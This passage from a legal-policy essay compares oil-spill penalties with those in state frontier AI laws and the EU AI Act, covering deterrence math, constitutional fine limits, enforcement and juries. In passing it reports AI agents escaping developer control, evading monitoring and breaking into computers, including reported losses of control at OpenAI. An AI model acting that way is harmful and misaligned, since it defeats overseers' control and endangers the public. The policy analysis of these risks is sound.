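One method used the formula N × c × Δp, where N is the oil connected to the well, c is how compressible the rock and fluids are, and Δp is the fall in pressure. Every term was open to dispute. BP's expert used a value of 6.35 for the rock's compressibility, based on laboratory tests. The government preferred 12, which BP itself, during the emergency, had called the most likely value. The government complained that only three of the 44 rock samples from the well had been tested for compressibility, and that the most fragile had been unusable.

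The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that 4 million barrels of oil had been released, then subtracted the 810,000 that BP and others had captured before the oil touched seawater.

| Whose estimate | Barrels discharged into the Gulf | Maximum at $4,300 a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 2.45 million | $10.5 billion |
| The court | 3.19 million | $13.7 billion |
| The US government | 4.19 million | $18.0 billion |

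About $7.5 billion therefore depended on the argument about geology, even though the government's figure was less than twice BP's. Estimates of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of 100, and under Weil's scheme the award would differ by the same factor.

Charging by the barrel also gives a company a reason to limit a spill that has already started. Capturing some of the oil reduced BP's maximum penalty by about $3.5 billion. A fixed fine has no such effect, because further harm doesn't increase the fine once a company owes the maximum.

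### What BP, Transocean and Halliburton paid

The per-barrel figure is a maximum, and to set a penalty below it the court must consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability, any profit from the violation, other penalties for the same incident, past violations, efforts to limit the damage and the effect of the penalty on the company. SB 53 lists only one factor for a court to consider, the severity of the violation.

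BP settled before the judge had to choose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* puts the civil penalty at $5.5 billion plus interest, part of a $20.8 billion settlement. That is about $1,720 a barrel, or 40% of the maximum. The government accepted less than it might have won in court, according to an NPR report in WFDD's *U.S. Resolves Claims Against BP Over Deepwater Horizon Spill*. It also avoided the risk that BP would overturn the finding of gross negligence on appeal, which would have lowered the rate.

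BP owed no punitive damages because of precedent in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, on when a company has to pay them for its employees' recklessness. The judge thought BP's employees had behaved badly enough to deserve them. In Exxon's case, the Ninth Circuit's rule had let the Alaska jury hold the company responsible for a reckless captain because he was a manager. The Supreme Court split evenly on the question when it heard that case, which left the matter unsettled. The two companies therefore got different results under the same federal maritime law, partly because of where the oil spilled.

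The civil penalty didn't have this problem because, in the 1990 Act, Congress had removed a requirement that the misconduct be within the owner's "privity and knowledge" before the government could seek the higher penalty. California's punitive damages statute still has a similar hurdle for misconduct that managers didn't know about, but SB 53's civil penalty doesn't.

Private claims did reach Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. Days before the ruling on fault, it agreed to pay private plaintiffs $1.1 billion, Courthouse News reported. The judge then assigned Halliburton 3% of the fault and found that it had been no worse than negligent, so it wouldn't have owed punitive damages. The payment reportedly settled nearly all of the company's exposure, so it reflects the risk Halliburton saw in the whole litigation, not only in the punitive claims.

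Transocean, which owned the rig, also settled punitive claims with private plaintiffs. The judge assigned it 30% of the fault but likewise found only ordinary negligence. It still incurred a $1 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act and $400 million in criminal fines and penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

| | Exxon after the Exxon Valdez | BP after Deepwater Horizon |
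|---|---|---|
| Oil discharged | About 260,000 barrels | 3.19 million barrels |
| Civil penalty | None | $5.5 billion |
| Criminal case | $25 million fine and $100 million restitution | $4 billion in fines, penalties and restitution |
| Punitive damages | $507.5 million plus interest | None |
| Time from the spill to the penalty settlement or final punitive ruling | 19 years | About 5 years |

### Large sums, but only after the harm

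Comparing the two rows for civil penalties and punitive damages suggests that a statute's wording matters more than whether the government or private plaintiffs collect the money. The government's 1991 punishment of Exxon was tiny compared with the jury's. After Congress tied the civil penalty to a physical measure of the harm, the government could obtain billions without a jury setting the amount.

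Neither tool yielded the full amount that seemed possible at the start. Courts cut the Exxon verdict by 90%, and BP settled for 60% less than its maximum penalty. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the jury had awarded $5 billion, while no judge had ordered BP to pay $13.7 billion. But a developer estimating its future liability would have to discount both jury verdicts and maximum penalties.

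Both companies could pay. Exxon posted a bond for the full $5 billion while it appealed. Its parent company guaranteed the fine imposed on its shipping subsidiary, and BP's parent companies guaranteed the payments by the subsidiary that the government had sued. BP could also pay over time. An AI developer without a wealthy parent company might be unable to offer such a bond or guarantee, and a catastrophe could cost far more than either spill.

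All the money also came after the harm. The per-barrel penalty was already law when BP's manager accepted the failed pressure test, but the prospect of a multibillion-dollar fine didn't lead him to repeat the test. This shows that a threat to a company's finances has to influence the employees who make safety decisions. It doesn't prove the penalty was useless, since nobody can count the spills it prevented. An AI company could face the same problem if its engineers were under pressure to release a model and would pay none of the penalty themselves.

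### AI harm has no barrel

A barrel of oil is a good unit for setting a penalty because it is the same in every spill, experts can estimate the number spilled afterwards, and more barrels usually mean more damage, though not in exact proportion. Exxon's $900 million civil settlement came to about $3,500 a barrel, while BP's $8.1 billion for natural resources came to about $2,500, before adjusting for inflation. But a legislature can still set a penalty per barrel in advance without being badly wrong.

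AI has no equivalent unit. Suppose a state charged $10,000 for every computer that an AI agent broke into. An agent that got into 100,000 home printers and did nothing else would cost its developer $1 billion, while one that got into a single computer at a power station and blacked out a city would cost its developer $10,000. Charging per stolen record would have the same weakness, and neither unit would capture help with a biological weapon. Training compute, the base for penalties in SB 1047, is easy to count but measures the size of the model instead of the damage.

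Deaths would be a better unit for the worst cases, and a legislature could set a penalty for each one. But the total would soon exceed what any developer could pay, and there would be no penalty until somebody died. Likewise, if BP's crew had stopped the blowout at the last minute, no oil would have reached the Gulf and the maximum penalty under the oil formula would have been zero, however reckless the crew had been.

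To penalise dangerous conduct before it causes harm, a state needs something to count, such as the days the conduct lasts. In Exxon's case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Clean Water Act has criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day for negligent violations and $50,000 a day for knowing ones. At $50,000 a day, a developer that knowingly ran a model for a year without a promised safeguard would owe up to about $18 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted a single violation. A daily fine would also give the developer a reason to fix the problem sooner. But a day without a safeguard may be harmless for one model and extremely dangerous for another, so the legislature would still have to decide how large the daily fine should be.

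## How the penalties compare with revenue and expected harm

The highest penalty for a single violation in any enacted state frontier AI law is $3 million, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every half hour. A small fine can still deter a violation if breaking the rule saves the company less than the fine, so the maximum penalties need to be compared with what the company gains from a violation and the harm the violation risks.

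| Law | Maximum for a first violation | What the maximum scales with | Is harm needed? | Later violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of training compute cost | What the computing power cost | Yes, or an imminent threat | 30% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | Number of violations | No | Same maximum |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | $10 million | Number of violations | No | $30 million |
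| RAISE Act, final text | $1 million | Number of violations | No | $3 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | Number of violations | No | $3 million |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | $2,500 | Number of violations | No | Same maximum |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company's revenue in the previous financial year | No, but intent or negligence is | Same maximum |

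Readers who look up the New York law may find the wrong figures. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still lists maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, although the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that article. The replacement, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but large developers don't need a safety framework until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois therefore can't penalise a company for breaking its framework during the law's first year.

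The UCL doesn't raise its maximum penalty for repeat offenders, but a judge can consider persistence when setting a penalty below that maximum. The law also covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition (LegalFix, *Section 17206*, 2019), so the state doesn't have to wait for harm.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, imposes the EU fine without first going to court, so the fine isn't a civil penalty in the American sense. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, which the state frontier laws don't require. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading information, or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. It must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A company can appeal to the EU's Court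 of Justice, which can raise the fine as well as lower it.

### Ten minutes of revenue

Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September Axios report based on unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, or $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a later Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, put it at $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months. Reuters couldn't verify the November figure, but a source had told the agency in October that the September rate was also $50 billion (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). The lower figure therefore looks more reliable. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes.

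Even that number is partly a projection, since it extends recent use of OpenAI's products over a whole year. OpenAI's actual revenue from July to September was $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or $1 million every 13 minutes. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the same quarter, or $1 million every eight minutes, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

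The next table compares a company that has $50 billion in annual revenue with one that has $500 million, the level above which the state laws count a frontier developer as large.

| Maximum for one violation | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year | Time to earn it at $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| $3 million (later violation in New York and Illinois) | 32 minutes | 2.2 days |
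| $10 million (first violation, June 2025 RAISE text) | 1.8 hours | 7 days |
| $100 million (SB 1047, for a model with $1 billion of training compute) | 17.5 hours | 73 days |
| 3% of turnover (EU) | 11 days | 11 days |

A fixed maximum is a hundred times larger relative to revenue for the smaller company, while the EU's percentage is the same for both. But the EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the fine is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled in a year, and for a company growing at that pace, a 3% fine could come to about 1% of current revenue.

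Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company would save by breaking the rule, not just on its revenue. For a large AI developer, the main saving may be time. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost the company 1% of that week's revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the delay would cost $9.6 million, before counting the cost of the test. That is nearly ten times the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so the company would gain by skipping the test even if it were certain to be caught. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the same delay would cost only $96,000, and a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty would be enough to deter it from skipping the test.

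Revenue also doesn't show how much money a company has to spare. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI makes large losses and has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. OpenAI told the newspaper's source that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Even with those losses and commitments, a $1 million penalty would make no meaningful difference to its finances.

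### Charging for the violation instead of the near miss

A civil penalty has one great advantage over punitive damages when the danger is catastrophic, which is that it can be much smaller and deter just as well. Take conduct with an expected loss of $100 million, as in the example used for Weil's proposal, and suppose it consists of breaking a safety rule. If the attorney general discovers and proves half of such violations, the penalty that makes the developer expect to pay for the risk is:

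**$100 million ÷ 0.5 = $200 million**

A punitive award that a court could impose only after a near miss with a 2% chance of happening would have to be $5 billion. The civil penalty can be 25 times smaller because the state has 25 times as many chances to collect it.

The penalty's smaller size matters most when the developer has limited assets. A developer worth $1 billion could pay the $200 million penalty in full, so it would expect to pay $100 million, the full cost of the risk. It could pay only a fifth of the $5 billion award, so it would expect to pay $20 million. The penalty would also apply to a developer whose model gives no warning before it causes a disaster, provided the developer broke a rule.

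This argument depends on how often the state catches violations. If it caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to be $1 billion, and at one in fifty it would have to be $5 billion, the same as the near-miss award. Without audits, whistleblowers or some similar source of information, the state may have no advantage over a plaintiff who waits for an accident.

The penalty should also cover only the risk that the violation adds. Suppose the skipped test would have revealed the dangerous flaw 30% of the time, and the developer would then have fixed it. Skipping the test accounts for $30 million of the $100 million expected loss, and the right penalty is $60 million. The other $70 million comes from releasing the model, which SB 53 doesn't penalize, although New York's June 2025 ban on unreasonably risky releases might have. Weil's punitive damages would cover it whether or not the developer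 broke a rule.

### How far each law falls short of $200 million

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Expected payment at a 50% chance | Violations needed to reach $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | 200 |
| Final RAISE Act; Illinois | $1 million | $500,000 | 68 |
| June 2025 RAISE text | $10 million | $5 million | 8 |
| SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments, $1 billion of training compute | $100 million | $50 million | 2 |
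| UCL | $2,500 | $1,250 | 80,000 |
| EU, $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 1 |

The expected penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be at most half a percent of the expected harm, so matching that harm would take at least 200 violations. A court could count that many if a company had promised a daily check and skipped it for most of a year, but not if it had skipped one vital test before a release. The figure of 68 violations for New York and Illinois assumes that every violation after the first draws the higher penalty for subsequent violations, which a developer would dispute.

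All three state laws set the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. If the state catches half of all violations, a $1 million penalty covers the expected cost of a $1 billion loss only when the violation adds no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of that loss. A violation that adds a 1% chance would require a $20 million penalty.

Among the American frontier AI bills and laws, SB 1047 came closest until Wiener amended it in August 2024 to require harm or an imminent threat for a civil penalty. If the only harm likely to follow a skipped test was the near miss, which had a 2% chance, and the state always proved its case, the amendment cut the expected payment by 96%, from $50 million to $2 million.

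Of the maximums in the table, only the EU's exceeds $200 million for a single violation. For a company the size of OpenAI, it is many times that amount, so the Commission would have to fine well below the maximum to match the harm in the example. A company with less than about $6.7 billion in turnover couldn't be fined $200 million for one violation, however dangerous its model was. Revenue is no better a measure of danger than training compute, but a maximum only has to be high enough for the Commission or a court to choose the right fine below it.

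### Injunctions, reputation and later lawsuits

Defenders of the low maximums can reply that a developer also risks a court order to stop, which can cost far more than a fine. If a model brings in 10% of the sales of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, keeping the model off the market for a week would cost the company about $96 million in revenue.

That reply works better for the UCL than for the frontier AI laws, because the penalty sections of SB 53, the final RAISE Act and Illinois's Public Act 104-0538 don't mention injunctions.

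The best recent test gives little support to the idea that reputational damage also hurts an AI company's sales, even though businesses that give it confidential data have reason to care whether it controls its models. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Bloomberg reported that the company's revenue from July to September was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter, and Mills reported that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Sales might have grown even faster without the attack, but customers didn't leave in large numbers.

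Investors may be easier to alarm. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, so a fall of 0.1% would cost its shareholders $1.25 billion, more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty. The Hindustan Times reports that investors had grown more concerned by late 2026, but it attributes this to OpenAI's finances and weak sales, not to safety.

Discovery can also hurt a developer, because evidence that it ignored its own framework could help injured people sue and perhaps win punitive damages. A low maximum penalty makes this evidence less likely to come out, since the company can offer to pay the full $1 million before handing over any documents. An attorney general who can already get the maximum has less reason to spend years on a trial, though some would probably still insist on disclosure as a condition of settling.

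Injunctions, angry customers and lawsuits add to the deterrent effect of the fine, but it isn't clear that the total deterrent is large enough. They also depend on publicity, so a company that breaks its framework and keeps it secret faces none of them.

### When a large penalty punishes honesty

A penalty big enough for catastrophic risk could also make companies less honest. OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control that California's complaint cites. If each one had carried a $200 million penalty, those reports would have exposed OpenAI to more than $16 billion in penalties. Other developers might then keep fewer records of their tests, or test less. A developer that never tests its models' hacking skills avoids the risk of losing control of an agent during a test, but its customers may then discover what the models can do before the developer does.

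SB 53 partly avoids this by penalising a failure to report a critical safety incident, not the incident itself. But a developer that discovers it has broken its own framework still has a reason to keep quiet, and a larger penalty gives it a stronger one. If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught, confessing raises its expected penalty by $500,000 when the fine is $1 million, and by $100 million when the fine is $200 million.

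A legislature could remove most of that incentive by charging less to companies that report their own violations. If a developer that hides a violation pays $200 million half the time, reporting it for slightly under $100 million costs less on average. The developer still pays almost the full expected cost of the risk, so the discount doesn't weaken deterrence. California already does something similar in antitrust cases, where Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* requires courts to consider how far a defendant cooperated with the investigation. SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation.

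Large penalties could also deter useful work. A developer facing twice the correct penalty would spend up to $200 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm, or abandon a model whose benefits outweighed its risks. The danger is greatest where the duty is unclear, because a company can't be sure of avoiding a penalty if it doesn't understand the rule. For example, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over the meaning of one phrase in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI can tolerate such a disagreement when the maximum penalty is $1 million, but a $1 billion maximum might lead it to delay every release until its lawyers had removed all doubt.

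This is a good reason to keep penalties low for late forms and honest misreadings, but a weak one for a low maximum on knowing violations that create a serious danger. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 treated these two kinds of violation separately, but its maximum penalty of $10 million was still a twentieth of the amount in the example.

### How large a fine the Constitution allows

Legislators could enact much larger penalties if they had the votes. The main legal limit is the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause, which covers payments to the government that are at least partly punishment, including civil ones. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the clause doesn't apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit when the government has no share in the award. Civil penalties avoid the single-digit ratio from *State Farm* but have to satisfy the Excessive Fines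 Clause instead.

The Court set out that test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, as federal law required for anything over $10,000. Taking the money abroad was legal, and he was carrying it to repay a debt. The government sought forfeiture of the full amount. By five votes to four, the Court held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that forfeiting all the cash would be. Sentencing guidelines limited his fine to $5,000, and the only harm was that the government was not told he was taking the cash out of the country.

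A developer that faced $200 million for failing to file a report would cite *Bajakajian*, since SB 53 is also largely a reporting law. The state would have two good answers. First, frontier AI laws target the companies that would owe the penalty, whereas Bajakajian wasn't the kind of person Congress was targeting, such as a money launderer or tax evader. Second, his failure to report his cash hurt nobody, while a missing report about a model that had evaded its developer's monitoring might prevent the state from stopping a disaster. The Court also said that choosing the punishment for an offence is primarily the legislature's job, which favours a state whose legislature has deliberately authorised a large penalty.

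In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held for the first time, and unanimously, that the Excessive Fines Clause applies to the states. Indiana had sought to take Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he pleaded guilty to dealing heroin, although the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. The Court left the Indiana courts to decide whether taking the car was excessive. Under the ruling, New York and Illinois face the same federal limit as California.

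California's Supreme Court had already given judges a more detailed method in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005). The tobacco company had handed out free cigarettes at events on public land, and a trial court had ordered it to pay about $14.8 million. The Supreme Court agreed that the company had broken the law, but sent the case back to have the trial court properly examine whether the amount was excessive. The considerations it listed were the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

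The four considerations would not all favour the same side in a dispute over a $200 million penalty for skipping a vital test. Culpability would depend on whether managers knew the test was vital. Ability to pay would favour the state against OpenAI, since the penalty would be about 0.15% of the $130 billion on its balance sheet, but it would favour a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, which would owe 40% of that.

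The relationship between harm and penalty is the most uncertain of the four, because nobody would have been hurt. A $200 million penalty wouldn't look grossly disproportionate if the judge accepted expert evidence of a $100 million expected loss, but almost any penalty would if the judge counted only actual harm. No court appears to have decided how a small chance of catastrophe should count under a frontier AI law. The state would have a stronger case if the statute required judges to consider the danger a violation created.

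Comparisons with other statutes would help both sides. The developer could cite the antitrust law, which also has a maximum of $1 million per violation, and the penalties in New York and Illinois. But California also lets victims of price-fixing sue for three times their losses, on top of that antitrust penalty. The state could cite the billions that federal law allows for a large oil spill. It could also cite California's law on false claims for public money, which carries triple damages plus $5,500 to $11,000 per violation, according to the California Attorney General.

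The Constitution probably doesn't require a maximum anywhere near as low as $1 million for a company with tens of billions in revenue. Legislators could copy the EU and set the maximum at a few percent of revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, and reserve the top of the range for knowing and dangerous violations. A start-up with no revenue would still be hard to deter. A fixed sum large enough to match the risk might exceed everything it owned, and its inability to pay would also be an argument for reducing the fine.

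## Who brings the case and who sets the amount

A high maximum penalty deters a developer only if someone is likely to sue and the court is likely to impose a large amount. Attorneys general and private lawyers have different reasons to sue, and judges and juries may choose different amounts. Congress or the federal courts could also stop the states from enforcing their frontier AI laws.

### What each kind of enforcer knows and can spend

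An attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and filed its complaint a month later, IBTimes UK reports. A private lawyer usually has to sue first, then get the company's documents through discovery. She also needs a client, and the client must have been injured to get punitive damages. But injured people often go to a private lawyer first, so she may learn of a dangerous product before the state does.

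California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for its part of SB 53. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm involved in a case against the AI companies xAI and Stability AI, has more than 135 attorneys and claims in its advertising to have recovered over $133 billion for its clients. The comparison is crude because an attorney general can borrow lawyers from other units or hire outside ones. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court let local governments pay private lawyers a share of the winnings in a public nuisance case against lead paint makers, as long as government lawyers kept control.

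A private law firm that works for a share of the winnings has to choose cases that pay. In the near miss that did $5 million of harm, lawyers who received a third of the award would earn about $1.7 million from compensation alone, which might not cover years of expert work on how a frontier model behaves. Punitive damages of nine times compensation would raise their fee to about $16.7 million. If nobody suffered a compensable loss, they would earn nothing. Private lawyers therefore have the least reason to sue over near misses without victims, which are the cases where the state most needs a civil penalty.

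Private lawyers may also settle for much less than the law allows. Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'* describes a copyright class action in which authors expected about $3,000 per book from Anthropic before legal costs, or 2% of the maximum statutory damages. A group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, instead filed their own suit and asked for a jury to assess each claim.

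### Public enforcers also care about money

Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014) that public enforcers, like private lawyers, have reasons to seek large awards. Many state agencies keep some of the penalties they win. Even an agency that gives all its penalties to the treasury can build its reputation by announcing large awards. Lemos and Minzner expect agencies with these incentives to focus more on the amount and less on remedies whose value is harder to measure, such as injunctions.

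Their argument applies to California's consumer law, the UCL. The law splits penalties won by the attorney general between the state and the county where the court sits, and reserves the money for enforcing consumer protection laws. Penalties under the Illinois frontier law similarly go into a fund for the attorney general's projects. An attorney general who can seek $1 million under SB 53 or perhaps billions under the UCL has an institutional reason to choose the UCL, although Bonta had good legal reasons too.

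Seeking large penalties could distort which dangers the state pursues. Since UCL penalties can depend on how many people a company misled, an attorney general who wanted the largest penalty would prioritize a misleading advertisement over a secret failure to test a dangerous model.

Politics affects the choice as well. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. An elected attorney general who sues one of these companies may worry that it will leave the state and that voters will blame her.

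Voters may also reward an attorney general for suing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in five states, including Iowa, whose attorney general had led the 15-state demand for information about the Hugging Face attack. Her successor can pursue that inquiry or let it lapse. Private lawyers don't need voters' approval, so private suits are a partial safeguard against an attorney general who is unwilling to act.

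### What a bar on private suits leaves open

New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their frontier laws, but California's SB 53 does not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. In all three states, someone injured by a model can still bring an ordinary tort claim, and may be able to use a breach of the frontier law to help prove negligence.

| State | Can a private person sue over the breach itself? | What the breach could prove in an injury suit |
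|---|---|---|
| California | Not for a penalty, but perhaps for an order or restitution under the UCL | A presumption of negligence, which the developer can rebut |
| New York | Not under the RAISE Act | Possibly negligence in itself |
| Illinois | Not under the frontier law | Initial evidence of negligence, which the developer can rebut |

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a developer is presumed negligent if the plaintiff shows that it broke a law, that the violation caused her injury, and that the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to people like her. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done. New York and Illinois courts also consider causation and the law's purpose. Some judges applying New York law have refused to treat a violation as negligence when the statute gave private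 people no right to sue, because doing so would let them sue anyway.

Causation will be hard to prove for many breaches of disclosure duties. If a developer reports an attack a month late, the delay can't have caused the damage from that attack. It might have caused the damage from a second attack that the state could have prevented with an earlier warning. Causation is easier to prove if the developer left out a safeguard that it had promised in its framework and that would have stopped the attack.

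No court appears to have applied these rules to a frontier AI law. Even if a plaintiff succeeds, the breach proves only carelessness, so she still needs evidence of malice, oppression or fraud to win punitive damages in California. A developer that followed its framework could cite that as evidence of reasonable care, though complying with a statute isn't usually a complete defence.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) provides another route because it covers breaches of other laws. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's supreme court let a private plaintiff use the UCL against shops that sold cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal law on such sales gave private people no right to sue. A plaintiff could try the same with SB 53, but the developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

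### The nonprofits' suit to freeze AI development

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five companies under the UCL. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want an immediate order banning each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

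The complaint bases much of its case on the companies' own warnings. It cites a filing Anthropic made with the federal securities regulator two days earlier, which said that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

The suit includes no claim for compensation or penalties. Under the UCL, a private plaintiff can seek only an injunction or the return of money and property that the defendant wrongly took from her. Only the attorney general and certain local government lawyers can seek the $2,500 penalties. Voters further limited private suits in 2004 by approving Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers who had no injured client were using the UCL to extract settlements from businesses. A private plaintiff must now show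 that she lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

If private plaintiffs could collect penalties, a law firm that found one misleading statement read by a million Californians could threaten to sue the developer for $2.5 billion. That would give private lawyers a strong reason to police safety claims, but also to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement.

The nonprofits say they lost resources by having to divert them from other planned work to respond to the dangers of AI, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. A useful precedent for them is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association could sue under the UCL after its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Only time spent on the association's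 ordinary mission counted, not time spent preparing the lawsuit. The AI companies will probably question whether the nonprofits' work meets that test, since several of the nonprofits already criticised technology companies as part of their work.

A freeze could cost the companies far more than any penalty in the state frontier laws. But it is a drastic remedy, and California judges can decline UCL claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. A court might prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to isolate their test environments better. An injunction also does little about past conduct. A developer that ran dangerous tests for a year but fixed the problem before judgment would owe the nonprofits no penalty for that year.

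Matthew Platkin, who filed the case, is a former attorney general of New Jersey (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*), and some serving attorneys general have asked for similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending when the nonprofits sued (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Florida's case also includes negligence and product liability claims (Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*), the same kind of claims an injured person would bring.

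### When a judge decides without a jury

In California, a judge alone decides the state's penalty claims under the UCL. The state's supreme court settled this in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), a case county prosecutors brought over the marketing of a mortgage payment service. The company wanted a jury, and a lower appeals court agreed that a jury should decide whether it had broken the law, leaving only the penalty amount to the judge. The supreme court gave both decisions to the judge because the UCL relies on broad standards of fairness and flexible remedies that judges have traditionally handled without juries.

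OpenAI therefore probably won't face a jury in Bonta's case, because judges also decide requests to abate a public nuisance. A judge without a jury set the penalties against Johnson & Johnson.

The answer is less clear under SB 53. Its penalty section doesn't mention injunctions or make liability depend on whether a practice was unfair. A suit for $1 million because a company failed to file a report looks more like an ordinary claim for money, so the company could argue that *Nationwide Biweekly* doesn't apply. The next table gives the likely position under each law, though no court appears to have ruled on the three frontier laws.

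| Claim | Who decides whether the company broke the law | Who chooses the amount |
|---|---|---|
| UCL penalty | A judge | A judge |
| SB 53 penalty | Unsettled | Probably a judge |
| RAISE Act penalty | Probably a jury, if either side demands one | Probably a judge |
| Illinois penalty | Probably a judge | Probably a judge |
| Punitive damages in a tort suit | Usually a jury | Usually a jury, with review by judges |

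New York's procedural rules generally provide a jury when the plaintiff asks only for money. The Illinois Supreme Court has refused a jury for claims under the state's consumer fraud statute, because the legislature had created a claim that didn't exist at common law. The same reasoning would probably apply to the frontier AI law.

### Jurors agree about outrage but not about dollars

In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade tested whether people could turn their sense of wrongdoing into a sum of money. They gave 899 jury-eligible Texans short descriptions of cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, some rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, and others chose an amount of punitive damages.

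The researchers then drew simulated juries of 12 from the answers and used each jury's median as its verdict. The correlation between juries' verdicts was about 0.9 for the punishment ratings but only about 0.4 for the dollar awards, where 1 would mean that two juries ranked and spaced the cases in the same way. People largely agreed on which companies had behaved worst but had no common scale for converting that judgment into money.

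These simulated juries never discussed the cases. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), the same three researchers had more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, deliberate on awards. Discussion typically raised a jury's award above the median sum its members had favoured beforehand, rather than moderating it.

This suggests that jurors in an AI near-miss case would probably agree that hiding a dangerous test result is worse than filing a report late, but they might not agree on whether the developer should pay $10 million or $10 billion. The 1998 study also found that people chose higher awards when the victim had suffered more, even though the extra harm didn't make the conduct seem more outrageous. That is a problem for Weil's proposal, because if agents steal a few files but could easily have shut down a hospital network, jurors may be influenced by the small loss that occurred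 when they should be charging for the large one that was risked.

The researchers suggested letting jurors rate the conduct and having a judge or legislature convert the rating into dollars. A frontier AI law could do this by asking jurors to rate a violation from 0 to 6 and setting a range of penalties for each rating. The legislature would still have to choose those ranges, but jurors would only have to rate the conduct, which they did well in the experiment.

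### Jurors struggle with the multiplier

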